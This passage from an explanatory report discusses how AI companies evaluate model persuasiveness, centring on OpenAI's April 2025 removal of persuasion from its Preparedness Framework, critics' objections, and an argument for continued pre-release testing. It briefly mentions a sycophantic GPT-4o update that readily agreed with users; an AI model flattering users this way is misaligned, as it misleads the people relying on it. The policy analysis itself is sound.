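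These studies are a better basis for a safety decision than a test in which one model grades another, but they cannot show by themselves whether a model has reached the threshold. The threshold depends on severe harm in the world, which varies with how many people the model reaches and what they stand to lose. Researchers also cannot ethically try to ruin someone's savings. Google DeepMind therefore has to estimate the risk of severe harm from results on small, safe tasks, and another company could reach a different conclusion from the same results.

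### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had made persuasion one of four risks that the company would measure before release. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written persuasion just inside the "medium" level, which still allowed a release. The revised framework kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

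OpenAI explained that the framework now covered only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk also had to be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It added that many of the remedies would have to come from society as a whole.

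Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that OpenAI's decision looked like a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, objected that the company had ignored context, since persuasion can be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

The evidence partly supports OpenAI's position, because campaigns struggle to get people to talk to chatbots and most of the effect of a conversation fades within months. No known case comes close to the company's threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's investigations have also exposed operations such as Dark Clark, which a test of how well a model argues would not have revealed.

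But those reasons are a better argument for a low rating than for ending the measurements. The British experiments found a jump in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o. Investigations of misuse start after release, so only repeated testing can detect such a jump before the public uses the model.

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update nine days after publishing the revised framework. The old persuasion category would probably not have prevented the release, because it measured how well a model could argue for a position, not how readily it agreed with its user. A useful release test would have to measure both persuasiveness and sycophancy.

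OpenAI has also signed the European code, which commits it to assessing its most powerful models in the EU for harmful manipulation, regardless of what its own framework tracks. The necessary experiments would cost a modest amount for a company of its size. *Levers* already provides a design, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr needed only 1,500 people and six days to measure how persuasive a new model was and how much an honest notice reduced its effect.
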